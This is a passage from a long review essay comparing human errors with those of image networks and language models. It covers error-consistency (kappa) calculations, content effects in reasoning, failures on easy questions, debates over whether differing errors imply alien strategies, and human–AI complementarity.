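On the silhouettes, the models that were more accurate than people mostly scored around 80%, which lowers κ by only about 0.03 in this calculation. Their average κ was 0.40, so they were still somewhat less consistent with people than their accuracy allowed. The less accurate models fell much further short. Their accuracies would give an average κ of roughly 0.45 if they shared people's difficulties as closely as the calculation assumes, but the actual average was 0.28. The more accurate models therefore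 seem to share more of people's difficulties than accuracy alone would explain. This evidence is tentative because the weaker models also differ in their design and in how they gave their answers.

For some of the distortions in LAION-C, κ depends almost entirely on accuracy. On the checkerboard pictures, the average person was right 53% of the time and the best model 99%. With those accuracies, κ can't exceed about 0.03 whichever pictures the model gets wrong, so a low κ here shows only that the model made almost no errors.

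This explanation can't account for the decline that Fel and colleagues found. Their score compares maps of image regions and doesn't depend on whether an answer is right or wrong, so a network doesn't score lower just because it is more accurate than people.

### Errors, image regions and neural responses

Most of the opposing results concern different kinds of similarity, as the table shows.

| Study | What grew | Similarity to people or other primates | Change with growth |
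|---|---|---|---|
| Gokce and Schrimpf | Parameters and data, varied separately | Pooled confusions | Closer |
| Gokce and Schrimpf | Parameters and data, varied separately | Neural responses | Levelled off |
| Dehghani and colleagues | Parameters and data together | κ and shape bias | Closer |
| Dehghani and colleagues | Parameters and data together | Which images look alike | Further away |
| Fel and colleagues | Accuracy | Image regions used | Further away among the most accurate |
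| *LAION-C* | Accuracy | κ | No clear change |
| Athreya and Malladi | Accuracy | κ | Closer, then level |

These kinds of similarity can change in different directions even in the same networks. Gokce and Schrimpf found that networks' confusions kept becoming more humanlike after their match to neural responses had stopped improving. ViT-22B made humanlike errors, but its similarity judgments were very unlike those of humans. A decline in one kind of similarity is therefore not evidence of a decline in the others.

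A network can use an image differently from people without making different errors, as in the example of the hare on the grass. If most photographs of hares show grass, a network that relies on grass will usually be right, and its correct answers will count as agreement with people in κ. The difference affects the errors only when the hare is somewhere else, such as on snow, and the network fails where a person would not. More training data may include enough hares on snow to remove that error, even if the network still relies on the background.

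## Do language models fail on the questions people fail?

Language models tend to be less accurate on questions that many people get wrong, but the link is only moderate, and models also fail on some questions that seem trivial to people. Most of this evidence can't be compared directly with the evidence on images, because few researchers have calculated κ for language tasks. Studies usually correlate the share of people who answer each question correctly with the accuracy of one or more models, which compares average difficulty rather than individual errors.

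### What changes with text

In an image test, people and networks choose from the same short list of categories. Answers to a written question can be open-ended, so somebody has to decide which ones count as correct. A model can also decline to answer. If "I don't know" counts as wrong, a model that declines appears to share an error with a person who confidently gives a wrong answer.

Questions already on the web may be in a model's training data along with their answers, which researchers call contamination. A model that has memorised an answer gets the question right however hard people find it, so contamination can hide difficulties the model would otherwise share with people. Training text also contains people's mistakes, and learning those would make the model's errors more like theirs. The safest remedy is to write new questions, as Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues did in *Language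 models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022). Another is to compare accuracy on published and new questions. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* did this and found no detectable difference, but the models got nearly everything right, which left little room for one.

Unlike a standard image network, a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, because it usually picks each word at random, weighted by probability. Suppose a model always gets the same half of the questions right and has a 50% chance on each of the others. Its accuracy is 75%, but the κ between two runs is only 0.33. Researchers can reduce this noise by having the model always pick the most probable word or by averaging over many runs.

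Repeating a prompt can also change how accurate a model seems. *Language in vivo vs. in silico* found that with repetition, Bard's judgements of grammatical sentences became more accurate and ChatGPT-3.5's became less so. Newer models are also sensitive to small changes in wording. GPT-5 was the most reliable model in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), yet subtle changes to the prompts lowered its score by 18.3%.

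The choice of human participants matters more for language questions than for recognising pictures. Almost everyone can recognise a chair, but answering questions about logic or chemistry depends on schooling. A model might share many errors with school leavers and few with chemists, so there is no single set of human errors to compare it with.

### Believable conclusions

People reason less accurately when logic conflicts with what they believe. The argument "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly" is valid, since the conclusion follows from the first two statements, but people may reject it because penguins can't fly. They also tend to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions, such as "All roses are plants; some plants have thorns; so some roses have thorns." Psychologists call such influences content effects.

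Lampinen and colleagues tested 985 people online and five language models, including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, all from 2023 or earlier. Each person answered one question from each of three tasks:

- Completing a simple inference, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas.
- Judging whether an argument like those above is valid.
- Choosing which two of four cards to turn over to check a rule (the Wason selection task). For the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other", the cards might show D, F, 3 and 7. The correct choice is D and 7, but many people choose D and 3.

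People and models did well on the simple inferences, whether or not the answer was believable. On the arguments, both were more accurate when logic and belief agreed. Their main mistake was accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. When the conclusion was unbelievable, most people and models were more sensitive to the logic, though they still rejected some valid arguments. On the card task, both did better with realistic rules, such as requiring passengers travelling abroad to have shown a passport, but the advantage was only marginally significant for two of the models.

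Besides comparing types of question, Lampinen and colleagues compared individual questions of the same type. When people were right 20 percentage points more often on one argument than on another, the models were right about 10 points more often. For simple inferences, the same difference in human accuracy corresponded to a difference of about five points for the models. There was no significant relationship on the card task, where people did barely better than chance. The true relationships may be stronger, because noise in the human accuracies weakens the measured relationship, and each simple inference had only about six human answers.

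The models were also more confident (their first choice had a bigger lead over their second) on the arguments and simple inferences that people answered quickly. This held even after the researchers accounted for believability and for whether the answer was correct.

On the card task, people and models made different mistakes. People often chose the two cards named in the rule. Models did this less, and more often chose a card to which the rule didn't apply, such as F in the example. The researchers calculated the probability of each possible answer, rather than having the models write answers freely, and corrected it for how probable that answer was without the question. Without the correction, some models' mistakes looked more like people's, so the comparison of wrong answers depended partly on the scoring.

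Schooling probably affected the human results as well. Lampinen and colleagues cite earlier work in which mathematics students and academic mathematicians did better than most people on abstract versions of the card task, though fewer than half of their answers were correct. They couldn't test whether education affected their own participants' results.

The models may have copied these biases from text written by people. They may also have acquired them independently, because most of what people write is believable, and assigning a higher probability to believable statements helps a model predict the next word. Testing models on new questions rules out memorised answers but can't distinguish between these two explanations.

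Later models still show content effects, but reasoning can weaken them. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models with questions about plausible and implausible sentences of increasing complexity. At the sixth level of complexity, letting Claude reason before answering raised its accuracy on easy questions by 13.7 percentage points for plausible sentences and 48.9 for implausible ones. For Gemini and DeepSeek, however, reasoning helped more with plausible sentences.

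Small changes in content can mislead people and models in similar ways even when belief isn't involved. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* altered single words in questions about cause and effect to change the correct answer. People and models often failed in similar ways on these questions, and the mistakes were very consistent across models.

### Is there a range of easy questions that models always get right?

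Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found almost no such range. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were adding numbers, solving anagrams, naming the largest city near a given city, answering science questions and reformatting information. Each question came in 15 wordings.

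The researchers scored each question from 0 to 100 by the percentage of people expected to fail it. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, and adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored 35. For science, they used existing human assessments of each question. For the other tasks, they took a simple property, such as the number of letters in an anagram, and fitted it to people's expectations of failure. The scale therefore describes how hard people expect a type of question to be, not how many people fail each question.

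Models became less accurate as this difficulty increased, on nearly every task. But they also made mistakes on easy questions, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

Newer models also declined fewer questions and gave wrong answers instead. They didn't decline more often as questions became harder, so they didn't reliably avoid errors in any range of hard questions either.

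Some failures on "easy" questions may come from the difficulty scale. A scale based on the number of letters rates a short anagram as easy even if its solution is obscure. Language models also receive text in chunks that often contain several letters, so they may struggle to rearrange letters for a reason that people don't share. But this can't explain why a model might add two 50-digit numbers correctly and then get 3,913 plus 92 wrong, which is one of the problems Zhou and colleagues describe.

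The study didn't include models that reason at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.1. These show that the problem still existed in 2024, but not how common it was, because the examples were hand-picked.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tests later models more systematically, though it doesn't repeat the original experiment. It found that reasoning models still failed on tasks that are easy for people. They did well on famous puzzles but tended to fail when the researchers changed the puzzles to make them trivial, apparently because the models had memorised the originals, which is a form of contamination. A person who knows the original could make the same mistake by not reading carefully, but people would normally find the trivial version easier.

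### The wrong options that students choose

Multiple-choice questions let researchers compare which wrong answers people and models choose, as well as which questions they fail. When people write their own answers, two mistakes can differ in wording, substance or both. A question with four options has only three wrong answers, and researchers can count how many students chose each. Test writers call the wrong options distractors, and good ones reflect common misunderstandings.

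*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) used 3,202 such questions in mathematics, science, reading and other subjects. At least 50 students had answered each question, and the students were right 60.5% of the time on average. The ten models came from the Qwen 2.5 and LLaMA 3 families and had 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

When a model was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong option 49% to 59% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from choosing among the wrong options at random. The rates were fairly similar for the largest Qwen model (59% of 435 mistakes) and the smallest (52% of 1,781). But these rates cover different questions, and those the largest model still failed may have been the ones with one especially tempting wrong option.

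In this version of the test, the prompt included all four options and the model chose a letter. In another version, the prompt included only the question, and the researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to the text of each option. The match with students fell to between 39% and 44%. The first version is the fairer comparison because students also see all the options, but the drop shows how much the result depends on the format.

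Liu and colleagues also calculated an alignment score:

alignment = share of students who chose the model's wrong option / share who chose the most common wrong option

If 30%, 20% and 15% of students choose the three wrong options, a model that chooses the second of these scores 20/30, or 0.67. The models averaged 0.73 to 0.80, but the score doesn't correct for chance. In this example, choosing a wrong option at random would score 0.72 on average. Across the paper's questions, it would average roughly 0.6, judging by the scores and percentages reported there.

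The paper doesn't report how often two students make the same mistake, so there is no human baseline. In the example, a student who gets the question wrong has a 46% chance of choosing the most common wrong option (30 out of 65). A model that always chose that option would match the group's most common mistake more reliably than a typical student does. Here too, a model can agree with people more than they agree with one another.

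Faulty answer keys would also produce shared mistakes, as wrong labels do in ImageNet. People and models that chose the correct option would both be marked wrong, and that option would count as a popular distractor.

### Exam questions and reasoning models

Large exams measure how hard questions are for people much more precisely. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) used 339 mathematics questions from Korea's college entrance exam, with official error rates based on hundreds of thousands of students. The error rate explained 27% of the variation in models' average accuracy when the models answered almost immediately (a correlation of about −0.52) and 18% when they could reason first (about −0.42). Students' results predicted model accuracy better than the points examiners assigned to each question did.

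In a looser comparison, models also tended to be less accurate on math questions that people rated as harder. *RIDE* (2025) reports a rank correlation of −0.52 between human difficulty ratings and the accuracy of 35 models on 2,000 questions.

The amount of reasoning changed the models' errors enormously. The table compares the lowest and highest settings for three models.

| Model | Accuracy, least reasoning | Accuracy, most reasoning | Errors left |
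|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 8.8% | 93.2% | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.3% | 87.6% | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 37.4% | 99.4% | 2 |

GPT-5.1 failed on about 309 questions at one setting and 23 at the other, so any measure of the errors it shares with students depends on the setting. Viewing time has a similar effect on people in image experiments. Gemini 3 Pro made only two errors, which leaves almost nothing to compare. The same is true of good networks on ordinary photographs.

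Park and colleagues found that, among models with nearly the same accuracy, some failed mostly on questions that students also found hard, while others solved the hardest questions but missed easier ones. This gives some support to Zhou and colleagues' concern about newer models. But "easy" here includes questions that up to half of the students got wrong, and the exam authority doesn't publish error rates for the easiest questions. The exam therefore can't show whether models are reliable on questions that nearly everyone gets right.

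The models may have seen the questions in training, because past exams are public. GPT-5's training data ended around September 2024, and its accuracy didn't drop on the exam held that November, which is reassuring but covers only one year's exam. The models also had to write an answer to every question, so they couldn't guess from a list of options.

Strong models solve many questions that people fail. In *The Shared Word* (2026), which used Dutch word puzzles, models were generally more accurate on puzzles that more people had solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human answers were wrong. Three answers give only a rough measure of difficulty. If half of all people can solve a puzzle, three people chosen at random will all miss it one time in eight.

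Tests with few questions are just as uncertain. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) compared people with four models on 18 questions. Only GPT-4o-mini's accuracy correlated significantly with people's, at 0.53, and only with one style of prompt. With 18 questions, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant, so the test may have missed moderate correlations between the other models and people.

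Inputs that are hard for people aren't always hard for models. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) combined results from many studies of automatic grading and found that answers that human graders disagreed about weren't reliably harder for language models to grade. In CIFAR-10H, by contrast, image networks made more mistakes on the pictures that people disagreed about. Graders may disagree because the marking rules are vague, while a model may struggle with children's spelling that teachers read easily.

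### Two explanations for one story

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison. It used 160 items, each with the beginning and end of a short story and two possible explanations of what happened in between. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act." The correct explanation is that his phone rang during a performance, and the wrong one is that he jumped up in front of everyone.

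The 120 participants each judged 40 items, so about 30 people saw each item. Participants were right 78.8% of the time. Arthur gave the same items to seven reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, and to one non-reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3. People were 82.5% accurate on the items that R1 got right but only 47.8% accurate on those it got wrong. Across all items, people's accuracy correlated with the share of models that were right (0.67, after accounting for text length).

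Using several models helps because, as *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) points out, one model's errors reflect its own weaknesses as well as the difficulty of the item. But the results from eight models aren't independent, since language models share errors.

The models also tended to write longer chains of reasoning for items that took people longer, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.55 for the reasoning models. Averaging over 25 runs instead of using one raised the correlation for GPT-OSS-20B from 0.41 to 0.55, although Arthur also made the model's choice of words more random for the repeated runs. The estimate became stable after 19 runs.

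Arthur doesn't report κ, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. They imply that R1 was right on about 89.3% of the items and wrong on 17. R1 and a person would then both be right on 0.893 × 0.825 = 73.7% of items, compared with 0.893 × 0.788 = 70.4% by chance. If all the people were equally accurate, κ was about 0.24, out of a maximum of about 0.62. The correlation between R1's success and people's accuracy on the same items was 0.53, more than twice the estimated κ. A correlation from a language study therefore can't be compared with a κ from an image study.

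Human–human consistency can be estimated similarly from Arthur's figures, which imply that the standard deviation of people's accuracy across items was about 20 percentage points. Correcting for the noise from having only about 30 people per item gives a κ of roughly 0.22 between two people. R1 would therefore be about as consistent with people as they are with one another, unlike the image networks in the 2021 benchmark.

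This estimate is fragile because it depends on just 17 errors. The human–human value is also low, probably partly because of guessing between two options, and this makes the level easier to reach.

Some of the official answers may also be doubtful. People were right slightly less than half of the time on the items that R1 missed, so they would have done just as well by guessing. Alec, for example, could plausibly jump up in front of everyone, and his colleagues could then have to pretend it was part of the act. Some of the errors that people and R1 share may therefore not be real errors.

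## Do different errors mean that networks work in an alien way?

Researchers who conclude from a network's errors that it works in an alien way argue in three steps:

1. If a person and a network used the same strategy, they would fail on the same inputs.
2. They fail on different inputs.
3. They therefore use different strategies.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion is true if its premises are. Geirhos and colleagues use "strategy" to mean an algorithm, the steps that lead from an input to an answer. They hold that consistent errors are necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. A low κ can therefore be evidence against a shared strategy, but a high κ can't establish one.

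The second premise is true only to a degree. Geirhos and colleagues write that a κ of zero implies different strategies. Most of the networks they tested had a κ slightly above zero, and differences in accuracy limited how high it could be. Later networks scored higher. The argument includes no threshold of κ below which two strategies count as different.

### Other reasons for different errors

The first premise is strictly true only if the person and the network receive the same information, have learned the same things and never answer at random. Real people and networks don't meet these conditions, so they could make different errors even if they used the same strategy.

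Random variation alone can't explain the lowest values. Alvarez and Konkle found a κ of 0.54 between people's first and second responses to the same line drawings, although the participants' strategies presumably hadn't changed in between. If a person follows a stable pattern on some drawings and responds at random on the rest, a network with exactly that pattern would have a κ of about 0.73 (the square root of 0.54) with that person. That is well below 1, but far above the near-zero values in the 2020 experiments.

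Differences in image sharpness can lower κ much more. For example, one copy of a program might receive sharp images and get 90 of 100 right, while an identical copy receives blurred versions and gets 60 right. If the second copy fails on every image that the first gets wrong, their κ is only 0.29, about the same as CLIP's κ with people, even though both copies follow the same steps. Sharpness has also affected κ in real tests, where blurring the images raised one network's κ with people without any change to the network.

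Training raises a harder problem, because it isn't clear whether what a network has learned is part of its strategy. On line drawings, an ordinary ResNet-50's errors were much closer to those of VGG-16, a network of a different design, than to those of a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images. Differences in accuracy may explain part of this. The two ResNet-50s perform the same operations with different weights. If the weights aren't part of the strategy, the first premise is false, because one strategy produced very different errors. If they are, the premise can still be true, but any two people with different experience also have different strategies, so a different strategy is no longer a sign of anything alien.

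People differ a lot from one another. On the 80 silhouettes in Athreya and Malladi's comparison, κ between pairs of people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, yet few would infer that the least consistent pair see the world in ways alien to each other. With so few images, some of the spread is noise, but people also differ in stable ways. On the line drawings, κ between different people was 0.31, which rises to only about 0.57 when divided by 0.54 to remove the random variation. If accuracies are equal, a noise-free network that resembled people as closely as they resemble one another would have a κ of about 0.42 with them (0.57 × 0.73). A κ of 0.42 is therefore a more sensible standard for a network than 1.

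Xu and colleagues argue that people's errors depend mostly on the image when the distortion is mild, and more on the observer when it is severe. A low κ between a person and a network is therefore better evidence of different strategies on mildly distorted images, where people still agree with one another. It is also better evidence when the person and the network are about equally accurate. Accuracies roughly matched when people saw objects in unusual poses for 40 milliseconds, yet people's errors still showed little consistency with those of networks.

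A high κ can be misleading too. Xu and colleagues suggest that, because texture and shape usually go together, convolutional networks could match people on mildly distorted images while relying on different features. On severely distorted images, the networks no longer matched people. Convolutional networks tend to fail on the same images as each other, although Geirhos and colleagues note that networks of the same design often differ substantially inside if their training started from different random numbers.

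### Four meanings of "alien"

Even if the strategies differ, people who call a network's errors alien can mean several things, and researchers need a different measurement for each.

| Meaning | Example | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| It fails on different inputs | A network misses an object that people recognise | κ |
| It gives absurd labels | An alligator becomes a "cliff" | Misclassification agreement, or people's ratings of the errors |
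| People can't predict its errors | A model adds 50-digit numbers correctly but gets 3,913 plus 92 wrong | Asking people to forecast the network's answers |
| It uses features that people don't | A network recognises a hare partly by the grass | Changing one feature at a time, or comparing maps of the regions used |

κ directly measures only whether the errors fall on different inputs. It provides some evidence about features, but only through the uncertain inference from errors to strategy.

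A network can also be alien in one way and not in another. The network that relies on grass makes no error when the hare is sitting on grass. AlexNet's "bagel" is an absurd label for a yellow pattern, but people could often pick out the network's label when the alternative was a random label. If a network recognises a rare dog breed that most people get wrong, it differs from them on that input without doing anything strange.

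### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) discuss a cue-conflict image that combines a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. A network labelled it "elephant" with 63.9% confidence. "Cat" wasn't among its top three answers, which together accounted for 99.9% of its confidence. People generally go by the shape and answer "cat".

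The network clearly departs from human judgement here. If the researchers treated the texture as correct instead of the shape, the two responses would still count as a disagreement in κ, but the error would be the person's.

The label still makes some sense, because people can see the elephant's skin too. It is also fairly predictable, because when ResNet-50's answer matched either the shape or the texture of such images, it matched the texture about 78% of the time.

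A network can make this error because shape and texture nearly always agree in ordinary photographs, so it can learn to rely on either. Training on stylised images makes it rely mostly on shape. A network trained on ordinary photographs weighs the evidence differently from people, but it uses cues they can see and understand.

### Predicting errors and explaining them

The cat image is informative because the researchers changed the texture and kept the shape. Bowers and colleagues want scientists to judge networks by controlled experiments like this one instead of by how well the networks predict human responses overall. They reject the common claim that networks are the best models of human vision, and argue that predicting human responses well doesn't show that a network works the way human vision does. A digital clock, for example, can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock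 even though the two have different mechanisms.

Networks can reach the right answer in similarly unexpected ways. In one experiment, researchers added a single pixel to each photograph, in a position that depended on the object's category. Networks learned to use the pixel instead of the object, even when people could barely see the pixel. In later work, networks that relied on similar patches resembled activity in monkeys' visual cortex as closely as ordinary networks did, if the researchers put the patches in suitable places.

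Bowers and colleagues also accept that a model can predict badly and still share important features with human vision. They cite low κ values as evidence against strong claims of similarity, but they rely mostly on experiments that isolate one property of an image.

One of these experiments tested whether people and networks notice how the parts of an object are arranged. People learned figures made of connected lines and then saw two kinds of altered figure. In the first, a single line had moved from above its neighbour to below it. In the second, two lines had moved, but every line kept its place relative to the others. People rarely mistook the first kind for the original but often mistook the second. Networks mistook both kinds for the original, even after training on such relations between lines.

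Networks and people differed in a similar way on silhouettes. Making the outline jagged impaired networks' recognition more than rearranging the parts did, while the opposite was true for people. Networks that use shape may therefore use small pieces of the outline, while people use the whole.

Bowers and colleagues call for "severe" tests, which a model will probably fail if, and only if, it is wrong in some relevant way. κ doesn't meet this standard very well, because a difference in accuracy can lower the score of a good model, and a model that uses the wrong features can still score well. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) quotes their complaint that peer review encourages researchers to highlight similarities and minimise differences.

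The tests mostly used older networks trained on ImageNet. Some newer networks have a shape bias much closer to people's, so the claim that networks rely on texture no longer holds in general. But shape bias doesn't measure whether a network is sensitive to how parts are arranged, so a strong shape bias doesn't answer the objection about relations.

### Mistakes that nobody expects

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, focus more on whether people can anticipate errors than on how networks produce them. People's mistakes tend to cluster at the edge of what they know. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and may admit to not knowing the subject. Schneier and Sanders write that language models make mistakes scattered across topics and are just as confident when wrong. A model might be as likely to claim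 that cabbages eat goats as to fail at calculus.

Their essay contains no measurements, and experiments on language models only partly support its argument. Models became less accurate as questions became harder for people, so their errors weren't spread evenly across difficulty levels. But they also failed on some very easy questions, which makes it hard to know when to trust them.

Schneier and Sanders also describe ways language models resemble people. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, much as they alter answers in opinion polls. Models also tend to guess familiar place names, which may be similar to people's habit of relying on whatever comes to mind first.

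Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, define a strange error more precisely. It results from a change to the input that people either don't notice or consider irrelevant, and it would strike them as radically wrong if they knew the correct answer. Their example, borrowed from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, is a man called Roger who recognises pictures of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally calls one a hippopotamus. Most people would then doubt Roger's other answers too, even though he is rarely wrong.

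Rathkopf and Heinrichs apply this to medicine. Suppose an oncologist is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and an AI system in 990, and they disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. The system is more reliable, but Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that its judgement isn't necessarily better justified, because the nature and size of its errors also matter. People usually ignore these factors when assessing a human expert, because they make similar kinds of errors themselves.

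One explanation for strange errors is that people and machines arrange categories differently. People consider elephants close to hippopotamuses, but when a network is shown an elephant, its second most likely answer may be something people find completely unrelated. Results for distorted images, however, suggest that the two arrangements overlap considerably. When distortion was mild, several networks agreed with people on the wrong label nearly as often as people agreed with one another. Networks may still make radical errors, but these aren't typical of their errors as a whole.

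Rathkopf and Heinrichs also think it is practically impossible to predict the nature and magnitude of strange errors. This seems right about the exact label a network will give, which people rarely picked from a long list. It seems too strong about which images networks will get wrong, because people without machine-learning experience could usually tell which of two photographs was easier for networks.

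One remedy they consider is to use only models whose answers scientists would always judge similar enough to the truth. But no finite set of tests can prove that a model will never make a stranger error. The rule could also exclude a very accurate model in favour of a less accurate one with more familiar mistakes. If nobody could have foreseen an error, nobody may be to blame for it, so they want compensation for victims that doesn't depend on proving fault.

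### Patterns that people can't see

Some errors may look absurd only because people can't see what the network has detected. The philosopher Buckner considered this possibility in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020). He drew on an experiment by Ilyas and others, who altered photographs so that a network would mislabel them. They then trained a second network using only the altered photographs and the wrong labels, so a picture that people saw as a dog might carry the label "cat".

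The second network reliably labeled unaltered photographs correctly, although every label in its training would have looked wrong to people. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs and help to identify the category. When the researchers removed such patterns from the training images, networks trained on the new images were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs.

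One critic, Wallace, objected that knowledge had simply leaked from the first network to the second, because the first network's answers had served as the labels. Ilyas and his co-workers accepted this, but replied that the second network could have got that knowledge only from patterns that people can't see.

Buckner doesn't conclude that networks are right whenever they disagree with people. The patterns could be real properties of the objects, like the colours in a bird's feathers that animals with four types of colour receptor can see but most people can't. They could also be artefacts, which are systematic by-products of how an instrument processes a signal. A train's horn seems to change pitch as the train passes, although the horn stays the same. The change misleads listeners until they learn about the effect, and then they can use it to estimate the train's speed.

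A network could therefore use features that people can't see and still have real evidence for its answers. This doesn't make its errors harmless, because a network that answers "gibbon" after someone invisibly alters a photograph of a panda is still wrong about what the photograph shows.

Buckner suggests separating real patterns from artefacts by applying many different machine-learning methods to the same data and checking whether they find the same pattern. This test may be weaker than it seems, because networks trained on the same photographs tend to fail on the same images, so they could also share an artefact. Varying the training data as well would make agreement more convincing.

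### Could different training remove the difference?

Linsley and Serre agree with Bowers and colleagues that networks often use different features from those people use, but they take the success of the neural harmonizer as evidence that training causes this. If they are right, the alien features come from current training methods rather than from neural networks as such.

Linsley and Serre propose training networks on computer reconstructions of three-dimensional scenes, which could supply unlimited video from two viewpoints, like a pair of eyes. Networks could also learn by predicting what comes next instead of by labelling photographs. These ideas are largely untested. Earlier attempts to train on first-person video brought little benefit, perhaps, they think, because the video collections were too small.

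Bowers and colleagues cite an experiment that seems to count against this explanation. People and networks learned new objects that they could identify either by shape or by another feature, such as the colour of one segment. People used shape, while networks used the other feature. Networks did this even if they had already learned to rely mainly on shape, and even when the researchers kept 49 of a network's 50 layers fixed.

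The experiment shows that a preference for shape doesn't automatically carry over to new objects. It doesn't rule out Linsley and Serre's explanation, though, because training on one set of images is a poor substitute for a person's experience growing up. Both sides agree that labelling photographs is probably the wrong goal for a model of human vision. Bowers and colleagues point out that human vision evolved under many pressures and supports much more than naming objects.

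In another reply, Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend networks as a general framework for psychology, partly because researchers can keep extending them. Wichmann and Geirhos, who both worked on the 2020 paper that found "very different strategies", take a position in between. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), they describe networks as "promising—but not yet adequate" models of how people recognise objects at a glance.

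Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish between tools and models. A tool, such as a network that tracks an animal's posture in a video, helps scientists without having to resemble anything in the brain. A model is a concrete version of a theory, so a network meant to model human vision should predict people's responses and help to explain them. They regard the prediction of errors on single images as a strict test of how well a network predicts responses, but not of whether it helps to explain them. A network could reproduce every human error and still leave scientists with millions of connections that they don't understand. They accept that this may be unavoidable, because human vision may be too complex for any simple model to predict well.

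## What do shared errors mean when people and networks check each other?

A person who checks a network's answers can correct only the errors that the person doesn't also make. If the person and the network are each wrong on a share q of cases, then

share that both get wrong = q² + κq(1 − q)

The copying model from *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* gives the share of cases that a person and a network both get wrong when each has error rate q. The network copies the person's outcome on a share κ of cases, and a share q of those are errors, so copying contributes κq. On the remaining cases the two err independently, which adds (1 − κ)q². The table shows the total when each is wrong on 10% of cases.

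| κ | Both wrong | Exactly one wrong | Network's errors that the person gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 14.4% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 45% |

A low κ therefore makes the person and the network better checks on each other, but only if someone can tell which of them is right when they disagree. Someone who could always tell would raise their joint accuracy to 99% at κ = 0 and to 94.5% at κ = 0.5. Choosing between their answers at random would leave it at 90% whatever the value of κ.

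When a person and a network both misclassify an input, they may still give different labels, which shows that at least one of them is wrong. If they give the same wrong label, nobody notices the error. This happens with every joint error in a yes-or-no task, because there is only one wrong answer.

### When a mixed pair beats two people or two networks

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested whether a person and a network do better together than two people or two networks. They made 4,800 images by adding four levels of noise to 1,200 ImageNet photographs from the usual 16 categories. Each of 145 people classified 200 of these images and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The researchers also used five convolutional networks from the 2010s, from AlexNet to DenseNet-161. They retrained these on noisy images to different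 degrees, so some were less accurate than people and some more.

A statistical model then combined the answers of each pair. It assumes that each decision-maker has a hidden score for every label, and that the correct label tends to get a higher score than the wrong ones. The correlation between these scores was about 0.4 for a person and a network, about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. (These values describe hidden scores, so they aren't comparable with κ.)

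A low correlation helps because independent noise partly cancels out. Let s be a decision-maker's signal, meaning how far the correct label's average score stands above the others relative to the noise. For two equally good decision-makers with correlation ρ, the pair's signal is

s × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

Steyvers and colleagues based their predictions on correlations of 0.33 between a person and a network, 0.62 between two people, and 0.71 between two networks. With these correlations, a person gains 23% in signal from an equally good network and 11% from another person, while a network gains 8% from another network.

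The advantage disappears if one partner is much weaker. For unequal signals s₁ and s₂, the formula becomes

pair's signal² = (s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂) / (1 − ρ²)

With the same correlations, the mixed pair beats both alternatives only if the network's signal is between about 79% and 139% of the person's. If people and networks had uncorrelated scores, the range would be 48% to 243%. Across the experiment's 320 comparisons, mixed pairs also did best only in a fairly narrow range where people and networks had similar accuracy. A person paired with AlexNet, a weak partner, didn't always beat two people.

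Within that band, adding a network to a person's judgment can help more than adding a second person, even if the network is less accurate than a person. A person can also add more to a set of networks than another network would, even if that person is less accurate than the networks.

Confidence ratings helped the model choose between the partners' answers. The table gives the accuracy of mixed pairs, averaged over the five networks. In the first row, the model also corrected for each partner's bias towards particular labels.

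| What the combination used | Least noise | Most noise |
|---|---|---|
| Both confidences and bias correction | 93.3% | 74.8% |
| Network's confidence only | 92.5% | 70.7% |
| Person's confidence only | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| Labels only | 89.5% | 63.6% |

The network's confidence helped more than the person's, probably because the network gave a probability for each of the 16 labels while the person gave one rating. But even the person's rating on a three-point scale added five percentage points of accuracy on the noisiest images.

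### Who is right when they disagree?

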